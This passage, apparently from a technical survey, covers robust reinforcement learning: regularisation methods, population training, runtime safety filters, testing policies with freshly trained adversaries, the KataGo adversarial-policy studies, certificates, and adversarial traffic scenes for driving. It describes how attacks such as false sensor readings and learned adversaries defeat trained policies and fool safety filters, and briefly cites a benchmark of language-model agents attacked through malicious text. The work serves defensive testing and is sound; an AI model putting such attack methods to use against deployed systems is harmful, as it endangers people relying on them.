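RADIAL also accounts for whether a change would do harm. Within the limits from convex relaxation, it gives each better-than-average action its lowest possible probability and each worse-than-average action its highest, then trains the policy on the resulting loss. Changes between two equally good actions therefore matter less than they do under SA-regularisation.

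Neither method plans ahead. A policy can be perfectly steady under false readings and still choose the narrow bridge. WocaR, short for worst-case-aware robust reinforcement learning, adds an extra critic that estimates the return under continued attack:

Q_wc(s, a) = r + γ min over â of Q_wc(s′, â)

Here s′ is the next state, and â ranges over the actions that a permitted false reading could make the policy take there. Training then favours actions with a high Q_wc. WocaR can also weight the stability penalty by the damage a wrong action would do, so the penalty counts for more on the bridge than on the approach.

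Andam and colleagues compared these methods with the two alternating ones on simulated running, hopping and walking tasks. They trained each method for two million steps. Each pair of figures below gives the reward without an attack, then the reward under the most damaging attack they found. Training time is for the running task, as a multiple of the time ordinary training takes.

| Method | Training time | Running | Hopping | Walking |
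|---|---|---|---|---|
| SA-regularisation | 1.9 | 4,903 → 3,796 | 3,555 → 1,129 | 6,129 → 401 |
| RADIAL | 2.0 | 4,054 → 4,028 | 3,487 → 859 | 3,114 → 543 |
| WocaR | 2.1 | 5,666 → −89 | 3,317 → 596 | 6,403 → 185 |
| ATLA | 2.1 | 5,401 → 343 | 3,261 → 869 | 6,132 → 222 |
| PA-ATLA | 3.9 | 4,294 → 1,934 | 3,106 → 615 | 5,781 → 1,624 |

No method in the table was best on all three tasks, though the paper's own method, Adversarial Importance Sampling, had the highest worst-case reward on each. WocaR had the best normal score on two tasks but the lowest worst-case score on all three, so a high normal score did not indicate robustness. The two simple penalties often did better in these tests than methods that try to plan ahead, although planning ahead is an advantage in theory. The fixed number of steps may have disadvantaged the alternating methods, which train two learners.

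The test also ran each method alone, whereas earlier researchers often combined RADIAL or WocaR with SA-regularisation. *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou, 2026) gives a mathematical reason for combining them. It proves that the loss in return under the worst attack is at most the RADIAL term plus an SA-regularisation term, and derives a similar limit for WocaR. Training without the SA term therefore leaves part of the limit uncontrolled.

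Such limits can be too loose to serve as safety guarantees. For SA-regularisation alone, the limit on lost return is

J(π) − J(π_wc) ≤ [ 2R_max / (1 − γ)² ] × D_avg

where π_wc is the policy under the worst attack, R_max is the largest possible reward in either direction, and D_avg is the average change in the policy's action probabilities. No two returns can differ by more than 2R_max / (1 − γ) in any case. The formula therefore adds information only when D_avg is below 1 − γ, which is 5% when γ is 0.95 and 1% when it is 0.99. It explains why the penalty helps, but engineers still have to measure how much.

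The same paper offers a more practical way to set λ. The designer chooses a minimum acceptable worst-case return, and the algorithm raises λ when the policy's estimated return under attack is below that minimum and lowers it otherwise. A minimum return is easier to justify in a safety argument than a weight found by trial and error.

### Preparing for altered actions

Other attacks and faults alter the policy's actions. Nie and colleagues explain that earlier work modelled this in two ways. In one, the adversary's action has a fixed probability of replacing the policy's. In the other, the machine carries out a blend of the two actions. Both methods train a second learner.

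Nie and colleagues' alternative adds a critic that assumes the worst permitted error at every future step:

Q_adv(s, a) = r + γ min over |δ| ≤ ε of Q_adv(s′, a′ + δ)

Here a′ is the policy's next action and δ is the error. The policy trains on a weighted sum of this critic and an ordinary one. When the two critics would change the policy in opposite ways, such as steering closer to a gap and further from it, the algorithm removes from each change the part that directly opposes the other. An idealised version of the procedure provably converges to the best policy against the worst permitted errors, but with neural networks the algorithm finds δ only by approximate search.

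This kind of protection can worsen performance when it is used against the wrong threat. Lee and Lee tested both earlier action models on a single pole, where the disturbance was a push or a change in weight. Without a disturbance, the models' costs were 4.24 and 8.17, compared with 0.61 for ordinary training. They also did worse than ordinary training under the strongest push.

### Training against a population of opponents

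The merging car went round in circles because each side answered only the other's latest tactic. The double-oracle method keeps every earlier tactic in play. Bighashdel, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Policy Space Response Oracles*, trace it to a 2003 paper on robust planning. It starts with a few options for each side and repeats four steps:

1. Fill in a payoff table for the options found so far.
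2. Solve that small game, giving each side the best probabilities for mixing its options.
3. Find each side's best response to the other's mixture, from all possible options.
4. Add any response that improves on the current result. Stop if there is none.

On the table above, starting with a car that keeps its speed and a driver who tailgates, the method runs as follows.

| Round | Solution of the current game | Expected cost | New option |
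|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The car keeps its speed and the driver tailgates | 1 | Driver: cut in |
| 2 | The car keeps its speed and the driver cuts in | 10 | Car: slow |
| 3 | The car keeps its speed 69% of the time and otherwise slows; the driver cuts in 72% of the time and otherwise tailgates | 7.5 | Car: drop back early |
| 4 | The car keeps its speed 31% of the time and otherwise drops back; the driver cuts in 62% of the time and otherwise tailgates | 6.5 | None |

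The driver can now do no better than 6.5 on average, even knowing the car's probabilities. Dropping back is the best response to a driver who might do either thing, so this method found it, while alternating training missed it. The method never had to add lane-blocking, which gains the driver nothing.

Real tasks have too many options to list, so policy-space response oracles (PSRO) use reinforcement learning to find each best response and simulation to estimate the payoffs. Each new policy trains against fixed opponents, which avoids what *COvolve* (2026) describes as the moving target of an opponent that is also learning. In self-play, by contrast, a policy can lose the ability to beat older tactics.

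Each new policy requires a full training run, plus the matches that fill the table. Going from 10 policies a side to 11 adds 21 pairings. Bighashdel and colleagues report that the double-oracle method always reaches a solution in games with finitely many options, but in the worst case it has to add every option first, and for some games the number of rounds grows exponentially. Network defence is especially demanding because a single action can involve any set of machines, and 20 computers already form more than a million sets. *CyGym* (2025), a simulated cyber-defence game, handles this by using a critic to guide a search that builds each action piece by piece.

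Populations can also become too narrow. *Code-Space Response Oracles* (2026), in which a language model writes the policies as code, suggests that the solution often puts most of its weight on the newest opponent. The next policy then learns to beat that opponent and stays weak against the rest. One remedy that Bighashdel and colleagues describe is to give every earlier opponent a minimum probability.

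PSRO stops when reinforcement learning fails to find a better attack. This does not prove that the defender is secure, because a different search or more computing might still find one. The finished defender may also be a mixture of several policies, each of which needs testing.

### When randomisation or a safety filter is the better choice

Domain randomisation takes little more computation than ordinary training, since the simulator only has to draw new values at the start of each run. It suits conditions that vary without responding to the policy, such as the weight of a load or the grip of a tyre, if engineers know the likely range.

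In Lee and Lee's single-pole test, policies trained with random weights coped best with the most difficult weights, at a cost of 12 compared with 22 for alternating training. Under the strongest push, which they had not trained for, they did worst of the six methods in the main comparison, at 54 against 28. Random pushes were a better substitute for an adversary in the jointed-pole task, where they beat every method except the cost-to-disturbance ratio in most conditions. Engineers can therefore reasonably start with randomisation and add an adversary if a search for bad cases still finds failures. They have reason to include an adversary from the start if the system may face an intelligent attacker.

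A runtime safety filter works after training. It checks each action that the policy proposes and replaces any that could lead to harm, as the collision check in Li and colleagues' merging system does. In general form, the filter picks the action a that minimises

‖a − π(o)‖², subject to the next state being in S_safe

where π(o) is the policy's proposed action. S_safe contains the states from which the machine can still avoid harm whatever the permitted disturbances do.

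Suppose two cars are travelling at 25 metres per second, both can brake at 6 metres per second squared, and the rear car makes a decision every half second. If the front car brakes hard now, the rear car needs a gap of 12.5 metres to avoid a collision if it keeps its speed until its next decision, or 17 metres if it accelerates at 2 metres per second squared until then. With a gap of 15 metres, the filter lets the rear car keep its speed but blocks the acceleration.

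That protection holds for any policy, even one with a hidden backdoor, and engineers can check a short rule far more easily than a neural network. But it depends on the filter having accurate information. If the true gap is 10 metres and a false reading makes it 15, the filter approves an unsafe action. If the error is never more than 2 metres, subtracting 2 metres from every reading solves the problem, but no useful margin protects against an intruder who can report any distance.

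A filter also covers only the hazards in its model. One that models only the car in front may brake hard with a tailgater close behind. A hostile driver can also trigger the filter deliberately, forcing the car to slow repeatedly. The filter must also reliably predict an action's consequences. Stopping distances follow from physics, but no equation predicts an intruder's next move through a computer network. A filter there can enforce fixed rules, such as never disconnecting a critical server without human approval. Such rules limit the damage an overreacting defender can do, but they don't help it catch an intruder.

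A filter is the better choice when a hazard is known, engineers can predict it well from physics, and the sensors are trustworthy. Adversarial training is more useful when the danger comes from long sequences of events or from opponents whose behaviour nobody can specify in advance. The two work well together if engineers test the policy and the filter as one system.

| Threat | Method to try first | Main cost | What it leaves open |
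|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed but unknown weight, friction or delay | Domain randomisation | Little extra computation | Values outside the range, and deliberate attacks |
| Pushes or obstacles that strike at the worst moment | Alternating training with a restrained adversary | A second learner, with up to twice the experience | Forces beyond the limit, and new adversaries |
| Small errors in sensor readings | SA-regularisation, alone or with RADIAL | About twice the training time | Large false readings, and risky choices of route |
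| Prolonged false readings where a safer route exists | A learned observation adversary, or WocaR with SA-regularisation | Two to four times the training time | Attacks that the training did not find |
| Altered commands to motors or steering | A worst-case critic for actions | An extra critic and a search at each update | False readings, and outside forces |
| An opponent who changes tactics | Double oracle or PSRO | A full training run for each new policy | Tactics that the search or the simulator misses |
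| A known physical hazard with trustworthy sensors | Runtime safety filter | A calculation at each decision, and more interruptions | False readings, and hazards missing from its model |

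## Testing a trained policy with new attacks

Every training method leaves out some attacks, so a policy's success against its training adversary is weak evidence that it is secure. A stronger test lets an attacker study the finished policy and design an attack against it.

### The procedure

1. Freeze the policy, together with any safety filter that will run alongside it.
2. Train new adversaries against it, with the full attack budget that the threat model allows.
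3. Vary their settings, training algorithms and starting points.
4. Report the strongest attack and the effort it took to find.
5. Repair the policy.
6. Attack the repaired policy with adversaries trained afresh.

Freezing the policy lets an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm search for attacks, as in alternating training. It is also realistic, because many attackers face software that stays the same until its maker updates it.

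The third step is needed because an adversary that has found one weakness gains little by looking for another. MADRID, a method in Samvelyan's *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2024), searches for bad situations directly. It divides a simulated football pitch into 160 cells by the ball's position and stores the situations in each cell that are worst for the policy being tested. It repeatedly alters a stored situation and keeps the new version if it is worse. A situation counts as worse if a reference policy would outperform the tested policy by a wider margin from the same position, so situations that defeat both policies score low.

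Almost any complex policy has some weakness, so it matters how much effort an attacker needs to exploit it. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) proposes measuring robustness as the least computation needed to train an adversary that wins a given share of the time. A successful attack gives an upper bound on that amount, but a failed attack doesn't give a lower bound, because a better method might have succeeded with less computation.

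Testing a repaired policy with new attacks is the last step, and it is easy to skip because the policy usually does well against the attack that prompted the repair. *AutoDojo* (2026), a benchmark for language-model agents that read malicious text, reruns its whole search against each new defence because attackers can always adapt to the latest one. *Program-Level Adversarial Co-Adaptive Self-Play for Robotic Security* (2026) reports that attackers adapted in this way against a simulated humanoid robot, targeting the new defence itself.

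### How many adversaries are enough

Andam and colleagues measured how much the choice of adversary affects the result, using three kinds of learned attack on sensor readings. Two were the adversaries used in ATLA and PA-ATLA training. ATLA's adversary chooses a false reading directly, while PA-ATLA's first chooses a target action and then a false reading to induce it. The third attack, Robust SARSA, trains a critic on the frozen policy and looks for readings that lead the policy to actions with low estimated returns.

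Each kind of attack has settings, such as the learning rate and the length of training. The researchers worked through combinations of these settings to build 2,328 attackers for each policy, whereas earlier studies typically used between 30 and 200. For one kind of attack, they then ran 432 combinations against six defences and picked the most damaging 5% for each defence. The six selections barely overlapped. Settings tuned against one policy are therefore a poor guide to what will break another, and a small fixed set of attackers can make a policy look more robust than it is.

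Suppose 1% of possible settings produce an attacker that exposes a serious failure. A tester who picks settings at random will miss the failure 74% of the time with 30 attackers and 13% of the time with 200. If only one setting in 1,000 produces such an attacker, the tester will miss the failure 82% of the time with 200 attackers and about 10% of the time even with 2,328.

The result also depends on the kind of attack. On the walking task, the policy trained with PA-ATLA kept a reward of 4,701 under the attack that chooses false readings directly, 3,737 under the kind it had trained against, and 1,624 under the Robust SARSA attack. A tester who had tried only the first attack would have reported a reward nearly three times the lowest of these.

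Averages hide this kind of failure. If a policy scores 5,000 against 99 attackers and 100 against the last one, its mean is 4,951, but a competent adversary will choose the attack that holds it to 100. Andam and colleagues give a real case in which a policy with catastrophic failures had a higher mean and median than one with none. They recommend reporting the minimum, or the average over the worst few per cent of attackers. The choice of measure can change which method ranks higher. On the walking task, their own method beat SA-regularisation when scores were averaged over the worst 2% of attackers or fewer, but lost to it over larger shares.

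Faulty attack code can also make a policy look more robust than it is. The original code for SA-regularisation searches for harmful readings, starting from the true reading, where the gradient is zero and gives no direction. Random noise is supposed to move the search away from that point, but a bug shrank the noise, and most later programs copied the bug. This search was part of training, but the same bug in a test would have produced weak attacks and misleadingly high scores.

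The full evaluation of six methods took about 8,292 CPU-hours per task, or roughly 1,400 per method. A 64-core machine could evaluate one method on one task in about a day, but these tests used simple simulated bodies and small networks. A detailed driving simulator runs far more slowly, so its users will have to choose their attackers more carefully. Picking attack settings at random takes less computation than the full search, but in a trial with 7 to 56 random settings it never found a stronger attack.

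### The Go studies

The longest public record of a policy being attacked, repaired and attacked again comes from the board game Go, in which players place stones to surround territory and capture each other's groups. KataGo, the leading open-source Go program, learned by self-play and is stronger than the best human players. Before each move it searches through possible continuations, and researchers measure this search in visits, roughly the number of positions examined.

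In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) trained adversaries against frozen copies of KataGo. An adversary could run KataGo's network on any position but could not read its weights. Each adversary started by playing randomly against early, weak versions of KataGo and moved on to stronger ones as its win rate rose.

The first adversary won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search, and its training used 0.13% as much computation as KataGo's. It won by getting KataGo to pass too early and then passing too, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead under the scoring rules in use.

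The researchers fixed this by forbidding KataGo to pass while passing could still affect the outcome. They then attacked the repaired version and found a different weakness. The new adversary lured KataGo into building a ring of stones around a small enemy group, then surrounded the ring and captured it. KataGo did not defend the ring until it was too late. Against the repaired version, this cyclic attack won all 1,048 games when KataGo played without search and 95.7% of games at 4,096 visits, where KataGo is much stronger than any human player. Against the unrepaired version, it still won 72% of games at 10 million visits. The adversary loses to amateurs, so it had learned to exploit a particular weakness in KataGo without becoming good at Go.

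Tseng and colleagues then tested three defences against the cyclic attack.

The first defence was KataGo's own. From December 2022, its developer started a small share of training games (0.08% at first, later a few tenths of a per cent) from positions that contained the cyclic pattern. This worked against the known attack. *Adversarial policies in Go* reports that a version from May 2023 beat the original cyclic adversary in 1,882 of 2,000 games, even without search. But when Tseng and colleagues retrained the adversary against a defended version, its win rate rose from 0% to 92% with only a slight change in strategy, using 8% as much computation as the defence. Another adversary exploited an unrelated weakness, in which KataGo gives away two stones for nothing and cannot recapture because of a rule against repeating positions.

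The second defence was iterated adversarial training. In each of nine rounds, KataGo played 18% of its training games against the latest adversary and the rest against itself. The adversary then trained against the improved KataGo. Each version of KataGo soon learned to beat the adversary it had trained with. But the final adversary won 90% of games against the final version of KataGo, after training with 26% as much computation.

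For the third, the researchers replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which combines information from small neighbourhoods of the board, with a vision transformer, which can relate distant points directly. They suspected that the convolutional network could not recognise large rings. The new program lost 2.5% of games to the original adversary at 512 visits, but 78% to a retrained adversary at 65,536 visits.

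The win rates depended heavily on search. The last column includes the training compute for any earlier adversary that the new one started from.

| Defender | New attack | Visits per move | Attack wins | Attacker's computation as a share of the defender's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | Two-stone gift | 512 | 91% | 6% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Cyclic | 4,096 | 65% | 13% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Cyclic | 65,536 | 27% | 13% |
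| KataGo, May 2024 | Cyclic | 4,096 | 75% | 9% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Cyclic | 65,536 | 56% | 9% |
| After nine rounds | Last adversary of the series | 4,096 | 59% | 26% |
| After nine rounds | Last adversary of the series | 65,536 | 42% | 26% |
| After nine rounds | Separately trained adversary | 512 | 81% | 5% |
| After nine rounds | Separately trained adversary | 4,096 | 4% | 5% |
| Vision transformer | Cyclic | 65,536 | 78% | 467% |

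The defences helped somewhat. The separately trained adversary did well against shallow search but almost never won against deeper search, whereas the original KataGo had lost 97% of games at 4,096 visits. The vision transformer's attacker also seems to have needed a lot of compute relative to the defender's training, mainly because that defender had received little training. But five months of extra work on KataGo, and the positions from two more attacks, did not stop the next adversary from winning most of its games.

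The training that made the defender safer also made it somewhat weaker in ordinary play. The original KataGo beat the nine-round defender in 66% of games when both searched 4,096 positions. Finding attacks took 18 times as much computation as learning to resist them. Tseng and colleagues conclude that ways to generate varied attacks with less computation might eventually make the defence work, and they suggest population methods such as PSRO as another approach.

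*Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (Ju, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes a network that mixes convolutional and transformer layers. Over 720 games from openings that already contained a ring, it lost to the original cyclic adversary 23.91% of the time, compared with 70.44% for a purely convolutional network. Ju, Wu and colleagues did not train a new adversary against the mixed network. The vision transformer had looked even safer against the original adversary before a retrained one beat it, so it is unclear whether the mixed network would survive an adaptive attack.

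### Does the result carry over to machines?

Go differs from driving or robotics in ways that help the attacker. Both Go studies let the adversary query a copy of its target without limit. In *Neutral Agent-based Adversarial Policy Learning against Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Peng, Zheng and colleagues (2025) needed two million practice runs to train an attack on one map of the video game StarCraft, and their baseline method needed 18 million. If each attempt on a real road took one minute, two million attempts would take nearly four years of continuous driving, and the vehicle's operator would probably notice them.

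Physical limits also protect machines. A hostile driver cannot exceed the car's grip or occupy two lanes at once. Kuutti and colleagues limited their adversaries' speed and braking, and their retrained car withstood new adversaries much better than any Go defence did. A runtime filter based on physics can add protection, and Go has no close equivalent to this.

Other differences favour the Go defender. KataGo was already far better than its human opponents, and its adversaries could make only legal moves. Ordinary Go training pits the policy against an opponent playing to win, while a driving policy seldom meets anyone trying to make it crash. The defenders also knew which weakness they had to remove, and amateurs can learn to counter it by capturing the small group inside the ring first. If defences fail under these conditions, a claim that they work in a more open setting needs strong evidence.

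The shortage of practice runs makes it harder to discover an attack but not to use a known one. Human experts have learned the cyclic attack and can carry it out without a computer. Wang and colleagues note that attackers can also practise in private on any commercially available or open-source system they can run. A network defence product or a robot is usually easier to buy and experiment on than a driverless taxi.

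Peng and colleagues trained bystander vehicles to attack a driving policy in simulation. The vehicles had no part in the target's task, no control over the simulator and no access to the target's rewards. They still cut the target's success rate by 80% in a motorway scenario and 40% at a junction, which shows that an attacker can do serious damage through movement alone. The simulator was simple and the attackers practised against a fixed target, so these figures are weak evidence of what would happen on a real road.

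The Go win rates therefore don't predict how often attacks would succeed against cars or robots. The studies are more useful as evidence about testing, because each defence would have passed a test made up of known attacks. A developer who argues that a machine is different has to say which limit on the attacker makes it so, then test new adversaries under that limit. The argument should also consider how much computing an attack needs. The separately trained Go adversary took 1,401 days on a single graphics processor, equivalent to about two weeks on a hundred of them. A person who obstructs cars with traffic cones couldn't manage that, but a criminal group or a state could.

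### Certificates

Testing can find attacks, but it cannot prove that none exist. A certificate can do so within limits, because it is a mathematical proof that a policy's output or reward stays within a bound for every attack inside a stated budget.

The simplest way to obtain one is interval bound propagation, which pushes a range of possible inputs through the network one layer at a time. Take a tiny network that decides whether a car should slow down. Its only input is x, the measured gap to the car in front in metres:

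h₁ = max(0, x − 4)

h₂ = max(0, x − 8)

score = 16 − 2h₁ + h₂

The car slows if the score is above zero. With a true gap of 10 metres and an accurate reading, h₁ is 6, h₂ is 2 and the score is 6, so the car slows.

If an adversary can change the reading by up to 1 metre, x lies between 9 and 11, h₁ between 5 and 7, and h₂ between 1 and 3. The score cannot be lower than the value given by the largest h₁ and the smallest h₂, which is 16 − 14 + 1 = 3. This is above zero, which proves that no change of up to 1 metre can stop the car from slowing.

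| Largest error | Proved range of the score | Actual range | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 metre | 3 to 9 | 5 to 7 | Proof that the car slows |
| 3 metres | −2 to 15 | 3 to 10 | No proof, although the car always slows |
| 7 metres | −10 to 25 | −1 to 16 | No proof, and a reading of 17 metres keeps the car at speed |

The proved range is too wide because the calculation treats h₁ and h₂ as if they could vary independently. The score of 3 would require a reading of 11 metres for h₁ and 9 metres for h₂ at the same moment. More complex methods, such as CROWN, track part of the relationship between h₁ and h₂, which gives tighter bounds but requires more computation.

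For this network, a certificate based on interval bounds proves safety for errors below 2 metres, and an attack succeeds once the error exceeds 6 metres. Neither method shows whether the network is safe between those values. In larger networks, this undecided region can be wide. Andam and colleagues found a huge gap between the guaranteed limit on how far false readings could shift a policy's actions and the largest shift that a standard ten-step search found. A different search found larger shifts in a single step, so some of the gap was due to weak attacks.

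Bounds get looser over a sequence of decisions. Suppose the score also sets how hard the car brakes, and each point of score widens the gap by 0.2 metres before the next decision. With accurate readings, a gap of 10 metres grows to 13.5 after four decisions. With errors of up to 1 metre in each reading, the true gap must end up between 13.0 and 14.1 metres, because the car brakes harder when the gap is smaller, which corrects earlier mistakes. Interval bounds do not account for that correction. They combine the largest possible gap with the hardest possible braking, although the two cannot occur together, and use the resulting overly wide range for the next decision.

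If r is the calculated uncertainty on either side of the expected gap, each decision turns it into

r + 0.2 × 3(r + 1) = 1.6r + 0.6

where the 3 comes from the width of the interval bounds on the score. Starting from zero, r grows to 0.6, 1.6, 3.1 and then 5.6 metres. After only four decisions the proved range runs from 8.0 to 19.1 metres, about ten times as wide as the true one. A journey involves thousands of decisions, and the calculation also needs a reliable model of how the other car will behave. Proofs about single actions are therefore much easier to obtain than useful proofs about whole runs.

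A certificate also holds only under its assumptions. The proof for 1-metre errors does not cover an intruder who can add 7 metres, and it does not show that slowing is the right choice, which depends on who is behind. The certificate measures only consistency, so a policy that always accelerates would earn a perfect one. *Position* (2025) argues on broader grounds that certified robustness does not yet imply security, and notes that attackers need only one route left open by defenders.

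One such route is to remove some of a policy's available actions before it chooses, much as a disabled motor or a blocked command would. Kujur (2026) studied this attack in *When Actions Disappear*. In the largest of his simplified poker games, removing actions at random lowered the policy's average result per hand from −0.09 to −0.63, and a learned adversary lowered it to −3.00. The policy's inputs were all genuine, so a certificate of robustness to false readings would have remained valid throughout.

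## Autonomous vehicles: training against dangerous traffic

For a driving policy, the adversary is usually another road user. Kuutti and colleagues put their adversary on a simple simulated motorway, but most recent studies start from recordings of real traffic, often from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, a public collection of short scenes. These recordings contain hardly any crashes, so researchers alter them to create dangerous scenes.

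### Turning a recording into a threat

Closed-loop adversarial training repeats one cycle:

1. Take a recorded scene and let the current policy drive one of the cars.
2. Choose another vehicle nearby and generate many paths that it might have taken.
3. Pick the path most likely to cause a crash, given how the policy drives now.
4. Put that path into the scene in place of the recorded one, run the scene and update the policy.
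5. Repeat with the updated policy, which will face different threats.

The training loop is closed in two ways, since the policy's actions affect what happens next in the scene and its current behaviour determines which threats it faces.

Mei, Nie and colleagues (2026), in *From Attacks to Curricula*, use a motion-prediction network to generate 32 possible paths for the other vehicle. To choose among them, they follow a 2023 method called CAT, which multiplies three probabilities:

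P(other vehicle's path | traffic so far) × P(policy's path | other vehicle's path) × P(collision | both paths)

The first factor keeps the threat plausible. Suppose the second is the same for two candidates. One is a violent swerve, which drivers make in 0.1% of such situations and which would cause a crash 90% of the time, so its score is 0.001 × 0.9 = 0.0009. The other is a late cut-in, which drivers make in 5% of such situations and which would cause a crash 30% of the time, so its score is 0.05 × 0.3 = 0.015. The method therefore picks the cut-in.

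### Why a competent driver must be able to avoid the crash

In some altered scenes, the policy cannot avoid a crash, for example when a car in the next lane steers straight into its car too late for it to escape. Every action then leads to much the same penalty, so the policy cannot learn which action is better. It may instead learn to drive timidly everywhere, like the policy that avoided the narrow bridge.

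*Steerable Adversarial Scenario Generation Through Test-Time Preference Alignment* (Nie, Mei and colleagues, 2025) includes an example of timid driving. One policy trained against a rule-based attacker so aggressive that, in every scene, it hit a car following its recorded path. In later tests this policy crashed in 33% of scenes, against 44% for a policy trained on unaltered recordings. But it also drove about a third more slowly and completed only 50% of its route on average, against 62%, so the crash rate alone would have made the training look like a success. The researchers did not measure how many of the attacker's scenes made a crash unavoidable, so other features of the attacks may also have caused the caution.

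Mei and colleagues call a scene solvable if at least one policy could get through it safely:

max over π of J(π, scene) ≥ δ

where J is the expected return and δ is a minimum safety level. Nobody can try every policy, so they used a rule-based driver as a stand-in. It brakes when it predicts a collision ahead or to the side, and accelerates away from one behind if the road in front is clear. A scene passes if this driver completes at least 85% of the route without a crash.

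They then retrained the path generator on pairs of paths, one solvable and one not, to make it favour the solvable ones. The number of unsolvable paths fell from 606 to 20, or from about 4% of the total to 0.1%. The threats remained just as urgent. At the most dangerous moment of an average scene, the two vehicles were 0.58 seconds from colliding, both before and after retraining.

However, the rule-based driver knows exactly where every other vehicle will go. A real driver learns that a car is swerving only when it starts to swerve, so some scenes classed as solvable may be impossible without advance knowledge. The filter can also be too strict, because the rule-based driver does not steer around danger and may fail where a skilled driver would escape. A better stand-in would be able to swerve, have a realistic reaction time and not know other vehicles' paths in advance.

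### What the learnability-guided study found

Solvable scenes can still waste training time if they are too easy, and a scene that was hard early in training can become too easy as the policy improves. Running the policy through every scene to find the hard ones would be slow, so Mei and colleagues trained another network to predict the results. Its inputs include the policy's actions in 149 standard situations, called a behavioural fingerprint, and the actions the policy would take at key moments in the scene.

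Every 25,000 training steps, this network estimates the policy's chance of success, p, in each scene. Training then draws scenes in proportion to 1 − p, so a scene with p = 0.2 is drawn four times as often as one with p = 0.8. In the 10% of cases to which the network gave the highest probability of failure, the policy failed 88.5% of the time. The method depends on the solvability filter, because unsolvable scenes have the lowest p and would otherwise be drawn most often.

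The study used 480 scenes from the Waymo dataset, 382 for training and 98 for testing. Each scene lasted nine seconds, of which the first second was recorded history. Every policy trained for up to a million steps.

| Training scenes | Crashes in normal scenes | Crashes in adversarial scenes | Route completed, normal | Route completed, adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered recordings | 18.65% | 40.31% | 73.69% | 65.77% |
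| CAT threats | 15.95% | 35.77% | 75.73% | 67.68% |
| Solvable threats, drawn at random | 14.79% | 33.27% | 77.84% | 70.10% |
| Solvable threats, drawn by predicted failure | 11.80% | 31.37% | 79.30% | 71.66% |

The full method, in the last row, also learned faster. It brought the crash rate in normal scenes below 16% after about 564,000 steps, while CAT needed 950,000. Choosing scenes by either a fixed difficulty score or the policy's past results led to more crashes in adversarial scenes than drawing solvable threats at random.

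Adversarial training improved normal driving here, which is encouraging because over-caution often makes normal driving worse. But the policies were weak to begin with and were trained on only 382 recordings. Altered scenes add variety as well as danger, and a policy with far more experience might gain less from them.

The differences are also small in absolute terms. The full method had about four fewer crashes than CAT in each set of 98 test scenes. The improvement is more convincing in normal scenes, where the method's results varied less between training runs, with a standard deviation of 1.8 percentage points compared with 3.5 in adversarial scenes.

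Neither crash rate measures how often a car would crash on the road. The 98 normal scenes contain about 13 minutes of driving, so a crash rate of 11.80% means roughly 12 crashes in that time, or more than one every 70 seconds. No company could let such a policy drive a car. The study supports the claim that one training method works better than another, but it does not show that a vehicle is safe.

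The adversarial rate is even harder to interpret, because it depends on how often such scenes occur. If a car meets one every 1,000 kilometres, a 31.37% crash rate means a crash about every 3,200 kilometres. If it meets one every 100,000 kilometres, the figure is about 320,000 kilometres. (Engineers can use adversarial traffic to estimate real crash rates, but they need to know how likely each altered scene is.)

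### Threats from a different generator

Nie and colleagues' own scene generator, SAGE, lets researchers set the balance between danger and realism. Generators that only look for collisions can produce absurd behaviour, such as a car that spins on the spot or makes a physically impossible turn. SAGE starts with two versions of one motion-prediction network, one trained to favour dangerous paths and the other realistic ones. It then blends their internal parameters:

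θ = (1 − λ)θ_realistic + λθ_dangerous

Raising λ from 0 to 1 changes the other vehicle's behaviour smoothly from ordinary driving to aggressive cut-ins, with no further training. During adversarial training, both λ and the share of altered scenes increase gradually.

Against a car following its recorded path, SAGE caused collisions in 16% of scenes at its most realistic setting and 76% at its most dangerous. CAT caused collisions in 95%, but its penalty for crossing road lines was more than eight times as high as SAGE's. Driving this way gave CAT little advantage against a trained policy that could react. It caused collisions in 30% of those scenes, compared with 28% for SAGE.

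The researchers also tested each policy on threats from generators it had not trained with. The table gives the share of scenes that ended in a crash.

| Policy trained on | SAGE threats | CAT threats | Rule-based threats |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAGE threats | 31% | 31% | 33% |
| CAT threats | 37% | 30% | 39% |
| Rule-based threats | 33% | 35% | 29% |
| Unaltered recordings | 44% | 45% | 46% |

Some protection carried over, since every adversarially trained policy did better than the one trained on unaltered recordings. But the policy that did best against each generator was the one trained with it. The policy trained on CAT threats crashed in 30% of CAT's scenes and 39% of the rule-based ones, so testing it only on CAT would have made it look safer than it was. SAGE's policy was the most consistent, perhaps because it had trained on a range of attack strengths. These tests used held-out scenes,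 which are easier to handle than attacks by an adversary retrained against the finished policy, as in the Go studies.

*Adv-BMT* (Liu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) creates threats by working backwards from the crash. It chooses the time, angle and speed of impact and places a new car against the policy's car at that moment. A network trained to predict traffic in reverse then generates a path the new car could have taken to get there. Simple rules discard paths with impossible turns and paths on which the new car mostly waits for the policy's car.

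Adv-BMT produced a collision with the recorded path in every test scene, while CAT did so in 47%. A policy might avoid the collision by leaving the recorded path, but Adv-BMT does not check that this is possible. In the same test, its attacking vehicle also hit other traffic in 39% of scenes, against 27% for CAT. Adv-BMT covers only vehicles, so a policy trained with it gets no practice with dangerous pedestrians or cyclists.

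The study's most useful comparison is between threats prepared in advance and threats that change with the policy. Policies trained on prepared threats crashed in 25% of Adv-BMT's test scenes when Adv-BMT generated the threats and 29% when CAT did. When each generator kept adapting its threats to the policy's recent driving, both figures fell to 22%. Crash rates in ordinary scenes also fell, from 11% to 9% with Adv-BMT and from 14% to 10% with CAT. Each figure is an average over eight training runs. Adapting the threats therefore seems to have mattered more than the choice of generator, which is good evidence for updating threats as the policy learns.

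### Self-play as the rival route

Self-play needs no attack generator. The best-known result comes from Gigaflow, a system built by Cusumano-Towner and colleagues. It drove more than 3 million simulated kilometres between incidents, counting both collisions and departures from the road. That distance took 17.5 years of continuous simulated driving, at an average speed of about 20 kilometres an hour.

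That is far better than any policy in the tables above, but all the other drivers in that test were copies of the same policy, which had learned to drive alongside them. The figure therefore shows how well the policy drives among copies of itself. Gigaflow also did well among unfamiliar drivers, scoring 93 out of 100 on a standard set of routes in the CARLA simulator.

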